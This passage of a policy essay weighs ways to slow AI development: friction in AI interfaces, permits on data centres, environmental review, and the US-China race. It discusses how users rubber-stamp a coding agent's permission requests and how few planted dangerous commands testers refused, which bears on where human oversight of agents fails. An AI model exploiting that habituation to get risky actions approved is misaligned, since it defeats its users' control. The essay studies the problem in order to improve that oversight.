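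The best-known early experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to request the advice, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

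Later results have been mixed, and more friction has not always been an improvement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. In another experiment, showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the whole solution worked better.

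Explanations of AI answers also have a mixed record. In five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This suggests that designers should make answers easier to check as well as making people pause.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts for users on a more modern task, writing with AI. The 214 participants reviewed the AI's plan for each request. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

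The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking both questions did not help further and may have done harm. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by customer satisfaction could pick a weaker one or remove the prompt altogether. This partly supports Frischmann and Benesch's case for regulation, although a legislature could also choose the wrong prompt.

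### Approving without reading

In most of these experiments, people are asked to stop only a few times. An AI coding agent may request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day to run commands on a user's computer. This can lead to habituation, in which people approve repeated requests without reading them.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

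Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% is so low that a fairer test would probably produce the same basic finding.

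Suppose that an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, that each request takes five seconds to consider, and that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user would see a dangerous request every ten working days. If the user refused 5% of the dangerous requests, they would stop one every 200 working days, after spending about 28 hours reviewing requests. If the software asked about only the riskiest tenth of commands, and that tenth included all the dangerous ones, the user might stay as alert as the testers were early on. With a refusal rate of 17%, the user would stop a dangerous command every 59 working days, after about 49 minutes of reviewing. Five out of six dangerous commands would still go through, so an approval step shouldn't be the only protection.

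People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject many plans because they want something different, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A better design might ask for one careful decision about the plan and another before any action the user cannot undo. A short delay before such an action would also help, because users could cancel it if they had clicked too quickly.

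### When the law can require friction

In the United States, a law that requires friction may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. They apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to neutral limits on the time, place or manner of speech. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against Jehovah's Witnesses who had marched in New Hampshire without the required parade licence. In 1989 it let New York City limit the volume of public concerts, whatever the music, by requiring performers to use the city's sound system and technician.

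Frischmann and Benesch argue that courts could treat many digital speed bumps in the same way. The government would have to meet three conditions:

- It can justify the rule without referring to the content of the speech.
- It has tailored the rule narrowly to a significant public interest, though it need not choose the least restrictive rule possible.
- The rule leaves people ample other ways to communicate.

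A compulsory break after an hour with a chatbot, whatever the subject, might meet these conditions, but one required only before medical answers probably would not. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it singles out speech by topic, even if legislators had innocent motives. A law that looks neutral can also be content-based because of its purpose. A compulsory version of WhatsApp's limit could be content-based for this reason if legislators justified it as a way to stop false messages.

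Neutrality alone isn't enough. Frischmann and Benesch imagine a five-second delay for all international internet traffic and admit that it might fail even the milder test. The government would have to explain why it needed five seconds rather than two, and it would have little public research to draw on because companies rarely publish tests of their own digital speed bumps.

Recent cases give the argument some support. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes two federal appeals court rulings from 2025 that treated Florida and California social media laws as neutral in which sites they covered. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which views to convey are expression, so a company could argue that a design rule interferes with its speech. Judges may also treat chatbots differently from social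 media.

Laws that require a company to display a particular message face more difficulty in court. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have required social media companies to tell minors how social media affects their health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that the judge applied strict scrutiny.

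Minnesota's law requiring pop-up warnings on social media was on hold on 1 July 2026 (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). In August the state was still urging a judge to reject the industry's challenge (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026). Courts have been more lenient about factual and uncontroversial disclosures, so a notice that an AI agent is about to spend $200 would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a warning that chatbots harm mental health.

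Friction that applies to everything is easier to defend under this law, but the evidence on habituation shows that people soon learn to ignore it. Frischmann and Benesch suggest showing alerts at random. For AI agents, a more promising solution is to ask the user only before certain actions, such as paying money, deleting files or sending data outside a company. That would make requests rarer without singling out a topic. Frischmann and Benesch think that friction in online contracts might not raise a First Amendment issue, and the same may be true of friction in an agent's purchases.

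### Slowing public purchases

Public bodies buy AI systems much less often than programmers approve commands, so habituation is less of a problem. Free-speech law is also a smaller obstacle when a government sets rules for its own purchases. Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *Creating (positive) friction in AI procurement* that public bodies need to slow down because officials have come to treat AI as inevitable. He would prefer an independent authority to license its use, but he sees no political will for that, so he proposes friction as the second-best option.

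By friction he means a structured decision that involves people inside and outside the institution. The institution would study indirect effects as well as the quality of its data and its ability to manage risks, and it could stop the project at several points. He led a workshop on the idea in 2024, and the suggestions he took from it include these steps:

- Ask whether a method without AI, or with a simpler kind of AI, would do the job well enough.
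- Consult a catalogue of tools that already exist.
- Check whether the institution wants AI mainly because funding is available for it.
- Appoint an interdisciplinary team that works only on the project.
- Find out whether the system would remove a bottleneck or just move it.
- Pay for frontline staff and affected communities to examine the system and its results.
- Let members of the public monitor how the supplier carries out the contract.

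The question about bottlenecks is particularly useful. If a council uses AI to sort benefit claims faster but the same caseworkers must still decide each one, the queue will form at their desks. The caseworkers may then approve the system's suggestions without reading them, as programmers do with commands.

Sanchez-Graells offers no evidence that these steps lead to better purchases, and they would also delay useful systems. They are easier to justify for a system that helps decide who receives benefits than for one that transcribes meetings. An institution that had already decided to buy could also write its assessment to support that decision. A licence from an independent authority would be harder to get round, which is a good reason for his order of preference.

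### Harms that begin before anyone uses the product

Friction at the point of use works best when a well-meaning person would choose differently after some thought and still has time to do so. It can reduce hasty sharing, reliance on wrong advice, accidental payments or deletions, and badly planned public purchases. It may also help people who spend too long with a chatbot, but there is little evidence for this. *AI Watchdog* reports no known earlier test of cognitive forcing against manipulation in long AI conversations.

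Friction is much less useful against deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with an attack will wait 30 seconds or click through a warning. Identity checks and restricted access, as in Project Glasswing, may keep that person from using a model, unless its weights are open.

Friction for customers does even less to reduce dangers that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face attack or the theft of an unreleased model, because no customer is involved. In automated AI research, the developer is the user. A law could require the developer's staff to approve what their agents do, but the staff would become habituated in the same way, and they would probably have far more requests to review.

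## Delay through permits and paperwork

An approval step takes time even when the reviewers don't read what they approve. In 2022, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed making this delay the purpose of the law, though it is usually seen as a fault. The contributor believed that researchers had failed to make advanced AI safe, so the only thing left to gain was time. They argued that regulators have a terrible record of protecting consumers and workers but are very good at stalling growth, so an agency modelled on the FDA could help even if it did its official job badly.

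The author wanted the rules to be broad, vague and full of unrelated demands. Because the only aim was to obstruct, the rules would not have to protect useful production as ordinary laws do, and every politician could get what they asked for. One party could add forms about discrimination and the other could add forms about gender, and filling them in would take time that laboratories could otherwise spend on more capable AI. The author thought this would gain the world a few years even if China carried on, and expected governments to copy one another's rules anyway.

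One reader objected that DeepMind could easily pay for compliance staff but a small safety organisation could not, so the law might shut down the research that most needed the extra time. Others feared that the companies would capture the agency, or pointed to people who had died waiting for medicines. The author answered that such losses are small compared with human extinction.

That answer works only if extinction is likely and delay makes it less likely. People who have given up on safety research can still value the extra years of life, but they have little reason to expect a safer outcome afterward. Anyone who thinks the research might succeed should not want rules that obstruct it as much as other AI work. Supporters would also have to campaign for a law while hoping it worked badly, which they could hardly admit in public.

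### From a permit to a model

No legislature has adopted this plan, but limits on data centres can slow AI in a similar way, without anyone judging whether a model is safe. A developer usually needs suitably zoned land, environmental permits, a building and a power supply before it can switch on its chips. A delay in one of these steps holds up the compute only if the other steps have to wait for it. If a permit takes six months but the transformers take a year to arrive, the permit may add no delay.

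A hold-up that delays the whole project is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models a typical 100-megawatt American data centre. A one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the centre's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $441 million. The model rests on public data and many assumptions, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures.

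Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can buy chips in about six months, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. If spending continued on its trend, one company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch expected the longer lead times to delay it until about 2035. These delays come mainly from construction and supply, and permits add to them. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

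Epoch also estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a permit rule that delayed a tenth of each year's new capacity by one year would put the company about 26 days behind its original schedule. Delaying half of the new capacity would put it about five months behind. Local limits therefore have little effect on the frontier unless they cover much of the country. Even a national freeze might delay the frontier by less than the length of the freeze, because existing data centres would keep running. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a full year without construction might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because companies would spend their money on better research with the compute they had.

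### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to stop approving data centre connections until they had finished an audit (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). ERCOT stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found that only the environmental permits had resumed, although several reports in November said that Texas had lifted its freeze. By 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

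The pause probably held back much less compute than the headlines suggested. ERCOT's queue contained more than 1,800 projects, and their developers had requested about five times as much power as Texas has ever used at once. Many of these projects would never have been built. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier. It excluded 373 others from its first group study, and these accounted for well over half of the power demand it had sorted.

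The pause coincided with a large gain in information. Abbott had complained in August that fewer than 10% of data centre companies had answered a state request about their future power needs, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026). La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that by 5 November ERCOT had answers about community impacts from 93% of 465 projects. The two requests were different, but a company that can't connect until the audit is over has a good reason to reply. ERCOT might have gained some of this information without a pause, since it had already planned to audit several projects, according to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026).

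### How many ballot measures passed

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. The industry lost 40 of them, but that does not mean 40 restrictions passed. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the American election tracker Ballotpedia, gives a full breakdown.

| What voters did | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
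| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated a measure that favoured data centres | 13 |
| Defeated a measure that would have added a review | 1 |

Voters passed 27 measures against data centres, 25 of them binding. Other totals combine these with measures that failed. Crowell & Moring wrote that voters had passed more than 40 restrictions. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44, including 21 in Ohio. Bonatesta lists 15 restrictions that passed in Ohio and six measures favouring data centres that failed there, also a total of 21, so the consultancy probably counted the defeats as new restrictions. Even with the defeats included, its count is four higher than Ballotpedia's.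 The "at least 33" in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) was an early count of places that had voted to keep data centres out.

Until December, the industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review for large projects by 325 votes to 105. It had a second on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026).

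### What these limits hit and miss

Limits on data centres are a poorly targeted way to make AI safer. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that many of the Midwestern measures cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Electrical demand is unrelated to danger, so the cap could block a large site that stores hospital records while a frontier laboratory continued to train models in an existing data centre. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that AI is the main reason companies are building new data centres, but most of the work in operating data centres is still ordinary cloud computing.

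The company also decides what to give up when compute is scarce. Epoch expected that laboratories could keep making their training runs larger for a year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share of that compute. Customers and safety researchers could then lose compute before the next frontier model did. AI Futures Project's compute floors are meant to have the opposite effect.

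Developers can also build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a developer facing opposition in Memphis moved its project across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. The institute wants a temporary national moratorium partly for this reason. But a national rule might send construction abroad. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a data centre, and a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

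The limits may still be good local policy, because most of their supporters weren't trying to slow AI research. In *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida said that almost everyone he visited brought up utility bills and data centres. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that people in Harwood had worried about noise, water, air quality and traffic from a planned site. Someone who lives beside a gas turbine has the same complaint whether the computers it powers are training a dangerous model or storing photographs.

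Some rules address these problems, too, more precisely than others. The village of Perry, Ohio, now requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give financial guarantees. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which a data centre would pay the full cost of its connection facilities. Both measures directly address the cost to residents, and developers who accept that cost can still build.

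### Years of review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is the best-known American example of slow procedure. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving, funding or carrying them out. The law applies to a private data centre only if the project depends on a federal decision, such as permission to build on federal land.

Fewer than 1% of federal decisions under NEPA need an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of study, but these statements took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, put the cost of a typical statement at $250,000 to $2 million. That is very little for a large data centre, but in the Carnegie model, a year of waiting would cost a 100-megawatt site at least 275 times as much as the study.

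NEPA requires an agency to examine a project's environmental harm but not to choose the least harmful option, so a project can spend years in review and come out unchanged. Dickinson and Frazier quote the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as saying that "little information exists" on the costs and benefits of these studies, so nobody has shown whether the reviews are worth the time. In 1992 the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, told Congress that he was grateful for NEPA because the review had kept his department from rushing into the wrong technology for a new reactor to supply nuclear weapons. The reactor then became unnecessary because arsenals were shrinking.

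Nuclear licensing is stricter because the regulator can refuse an application. The company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for a small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished certifying the design in January 2023. Later that year, NuScale and its first American customers cancelled their project because the power would have cost too much.

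But licensing is only part of the reason nuclear plants are late. The commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Construction then took another 12 years, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Unfinished designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of the main contractor caused much of the delay after the licence.

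American nuclear power has a very good safety record. Researchers have not linked any deaths to radiation from the country's worst commercial accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. It's hard to know how much is due to licensing, because inspections, better training and the industry's own reforms also helped. Caution also did harm when safety concerns led the Tennessee Valley Authority to shut down its reactors in 1985 and coal plants replaced much of the power. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that air pollution rose near those plants and that babies born in the most affected places weighed less. A rule that slows AI could do similar harm if people turned to something more dangerous in the meantime, such as a less secure model.

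### For and against procedure

Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress* argues that AI law is heading for the same trouble. People with the most time and money dominate hearings, he writes, and those who would benefit later do not attend. At a zoning meeting, for example, existing homeowners outnumber the families who might move into new flats. Agencies often lack the staff to run the procedures legislators give them. Paperwork uses up money and expertise that could have gone into the goal itself, and some applicants are so unsure of the outcome that they never apply. He calls the result "procedure-induced paralysis" and expects small companies and public-interest projects to suffer most.

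Frazier proposes that the law define measurable results for safety and fairness and let companies decide how to achieve them. This is a good approach for faults that people can count, such as a chatbot's wrong answers about medicine, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. If nobody can measure how likely a model is to escape control, a regulator can't enforce a limit on that likelihood. It has to regulate procedures instead, by asking whether the company ran the right tests and let outsiders examine them.

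Procedure also gives people a chance to see and challenge a decision before it is final. In Texas, the environmental agency began issuing permits again before ERCOT had published its findings. Public Citizen, a campaign group, objected that the agency had neither shared the results with communities nor explained how it would use them. In Coweta County, Georgia, residents gathered more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on a data centre after commissioners voted three to two to rezone protected land. If the measure passes in January 2027, it will ban data centres throughout the county. But one organiser told CBS News (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*) that she thought data centres were necessary and did not want a ban. She objected to how the county had made the decision and to the site's location.

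That case supports both sides. A fairer process at the start might have delayed the developer by a few months and saved the project. But a late vote on a measure much broader than the complaint is a poor substitute for that. Procedure is most valuable early, when officials can still change the decision and outsiders have the facts. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) likewise argues that pauses work only if people use the time to gather data, increase transparency and work together.

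### Ways to limit the delay

Legislators can keep useful checks and still reduce the time they take, but each method gives something up.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | An official has to decide by a fixed date | Time for difficult cases |
| Expiry date, or sunset clause | A rule ends unless legislators renew it | Protection, if they are too busy or divided to renew it |
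| Delayed start, or sunrise clause | A rule begins only when an agency can enforce it | Protection until then |
| Exemption | Small or low-risk projects skip the review | Control over harm below the threshold |
| Periodic review | Officials check the results and correct the rule | Staff time and some certainty for companies |
| Fast track | Projects that meet extra conditions go first | Equal treatment, and perhaps speed for everyone else |

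In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and let applicants go to court if an agency missed the deadline. An agency can meet the deadline by doing more of the work before the two years begin, which shortens the reported review time more than the applicant's actual wait. Developers can similarly exploit exemptions for small projects. If review is required only at 25 megawatts and above, a developer has a reason to propose several 24-megawatt sites instead of one larger one.

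Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, sunrise clauses and mandatory reviews of whether a law has worked. Sunset clauses suit AI particularly well, since a compute threshold that covers only frontier models today may cover ordinary ones in a few years. Sunrise clauses are riskier because opponents could stop a rule from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency, though they do prevent an agency without experts from collecting reports it can't understand. A better version would require companies to keep records and report accidents from the start, and delay only the duties that need expert reviewers.

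Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will do the patient work these clauses require, so they would rely mainly on courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence and defective products. Courts learn from real cases and don't need predictions. But they usually act after someone has been hurt, so they can do little about a harm that nobody survives or that can't be undone.

The fast track is the most promising remedy for data centres because speed is worth so much to developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest quicker reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. If saving three months is worth about $178 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, a town could ask for quieter equipment and a new substation and still leave the developer better off. This works only if the town can shorten the wait, and the town should not create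 delays just to gain bargaining power.

### When no targeted rule is ready

IFP and Leicht both warn that governments without a workable plan may act crudely after a disaster. The data centre votes suggest that people may also choose crude measures without a disaster. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, communities across the country turned to local ballot measures, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Vox, quoted in *Public sees data center opposition as sole AI slowdown tool*, called it a problem that stopping a local data centre feels like the only way ordinary people can slow AI.

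Some politicians have deliberately linked data centre construction to AI safety. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would end only after Congress passed broad AI safety legislation. This would pressure the industry to accept a more precise law. According to a summary quoted in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, the bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections, which would reduce leakage of AI development to those countries. The export ban makes the bill less crude, but the moratorium would still hold up every new data centre until Congress passed the safety legislation.

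The companies may be partly to blame. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the backlash to their belief that they could put off accountability indefinitely, and says that local people can't check their voluntary promises. Abbott made a similar complaint about the companies that had ignored his state's questions.

Still, a targeted rule does not always prevent a blunt one. NCSL's *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026) lists an Oregon law from 2025 among the main state laws on large power users, yet Oregon later paused some permits for new and expanded data centres. Texas also passed a law on large power users in 2025, but in November 2026 regulators were still asking for comments on the contract that would implement part of it. Passing a law early may not help much if it has not been applied before people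 lose patience.

The rule also has to address what people are angry about. A good test for dangerous models would not lower electricity bills, so the FRONTIER Act would probably not have changed many of the November votes. Rules on power costs, noise and water might have changed more. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from the cost of powering data centres.

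## Who is slowed and who is not

The data centre that moved across the state line from Memphis is a small example of leakage. Nobody knows how large leakage would be for a rule on frontier AI. The debate over its size is mostly about China, but leakage could also happen by other routes.

A rule binds only the developers a government can reach, so rivals in other countries may carry on. People can also keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded. Companies can leave or keep a product out of places that regulate it, and users can get around their own government's rules.

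Whether a company gains by leaving depends on the kind of rule. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, so a company can't avoid it by moving its researchers and would have to give up its European customers. Meta kept new Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU in 2024. European users went without the models, while Meta continued to develop them. A limit on training, by contrast, applies only where the training happens. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) warns that a laboratory that found American supervision intolerable could relocate, spread out its work or publish its models.

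Companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming law, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. A frontier laboratory would also find it much harder to move than a startup would, because it needs data centres that take years to build and chips whose export the US government controls.

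### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best-documented case of users evading a rule on AI comes from Italy. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to them. The ban was sudden and covered only one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

The first results came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The paper reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, based on a single measure: the chance that someone released a finished version of a program, which dropped by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. The drop appeared only among users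 who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, is a revised paper that has replaced that one. It covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output. Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code they could not recognise as faulty, though it may only have distracted them. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity, so even the direction of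 the short-run effect is in doubt.

The evidence of evasion is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 52 points above the predicted level on Google's relative scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. According to *Beyond Code*, VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended. These figures don't measure how many people reached ChatGPT. Evasion was probably easier at home, since many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

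Programmers didn't need to break the rule, because GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, was still available. Evasion and legal substitutes therefore both weakened the ban. They could also weaken other national rules on users, such as a compulsory confirmation step that foreign services lack. The ban is poor evidence about limits on training, because Italians could get round it only while the model kept running abroad, and a VPN can't give access to a model that no company has built.

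### The case against slowing alone

The US administration argues that American rules would hold back only American companies. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wrote that month that the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed how competitive the race would be. In Paris in February, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. Koonin recounts that Trump has since tried to override state laws, and that he withdrew a stricter draft of his June 2026 order because he didn't want to obstruct American leadership.

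China does regulate AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that Baidu held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed their assessment. But this only partly answers Sacks, because China's checks delay products and exempt research.

Beijing has also shown no interest in a joint limit. It dismissed Amodei's proposal in September 2026, and according to Abiri it had already warned against any international framework that might contain its progress. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, China's vice-minister of science said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. As long as the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, an American call for everyone to slow down is easy to read as a request that China stay behind. That reading may be unfair to Amodei, but any negotiator would have to deal with it.

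Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, thinks the administration's argument fails even on its own terms. Deregulating to win makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he disputes all of them: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer despite the risks it took to get there.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on whether leads last. In a public contest judged by users, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 over 2024. The models have converged less than these figures suggest, because scores bunch together when every good model gets most of the answers right, and users may not notice differences that matter for hacking or research. In the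 joint government tests of hacking ability in 2026, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Abiri's examples are mixed on how much rules burden companies. Britain's financial regulator let some firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time for authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. More importantly, a rule that doesn't slow companies down can't gain time either, so this part of Abiri's case supports safety standards but offers little support for pacing.

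If an advantage disappears within months, as he argues, racing for it is a poor reason to give up safety, but a country that slows down alone would lose its lead just as quickly.

### How long the American lead would last

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from American models and discoveries. These are the group's own judgements, and it gives no data for them.

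The two numbers together determine how much America could slow down without losing its lead. Suppose the lead is worth six months of progress at today's American speed. If China would take 12 months to cover that distance alone, its unaided speed is half of America's, so America could slow to half speed and keep its lead indefinitely. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

| American speed compared with today's | Time until China catches up from 4 months behind | From 6 months behind | From 8 months behind |
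| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halted | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Quarter speed | 48 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| Half speed | Never | Never | 48 months |

The smaller lead lasts longer here only because China would have to be very slow by itself to need a whole year to make up four months. The figures are too optimistic for any row in which America keeps moving, because China could go on copying. Even so, it matters whether a proposal is for pacing or a pause, because on these estimates a halt would use up the lead in a year, while a moderate slowdown might not use it up at all.

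They also show that the share of the effect lost to leakage varies. During a one-year American halt, nobody would pass today's frontier, so the world would get the full year of delay. But the United States would end the halt with no lead and less room to slow down again at a more dangerous level of capability.

AI Futures Project would let the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It also thinks China might regulate in response, or that an agreement might become possible later. It further argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign intelligence service, so if they race, China might steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. Slowing down while they improve security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most, but only if the companies secure their models in time.

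### Whether copiers slow down too

The claim that an American slowdown would slow China assumes that Chinese developers make progress by copying American models. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports export controls and has an interest in making this accusation, but the accusation suggests that at least some competitors consider copying worth considerable effort.

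In late 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, using its combined capabilities index, it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch also estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That is roughly consistent with AI Futures Project's estimate of the lead.

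A short lag could mean that followers copy the leader, or that they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and make the same discoveries a little later. To tell which, researchers would have to see what followers did when the leader stopped, and no leader has stopped for long enough. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and its rivals kept going.

The true lag is probably longer than these figures, because developers can tune open models to do well on well-known tests and American companies often use their best models privately for months before release. AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on hacking, which is longer than Epoch's general average.

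Copying can't explain all of the followers' progress, and its contribution will differ by task. A follower can learn to write like a stronger model by imitating its answers, but it can learn much less from them about how to run a training cluster or design a chip. If the frontier stood still, followers would use up what they could copy and then have to do their own research. So it is plausible that they would slow down too, but nothing supports the figure of one year over, say, nine months or two years.

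### A race with two players

The dispute resembles a simple game. Each cell in the table lists the outcome's value to the United States, then its value to China. Higher numbers are better.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer a joint slowdown, which is worth 3 to each, to a race, which is worth 1. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing alone is worth 4 and slowing alone is worth nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hammond described among companies. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, warning that if it paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

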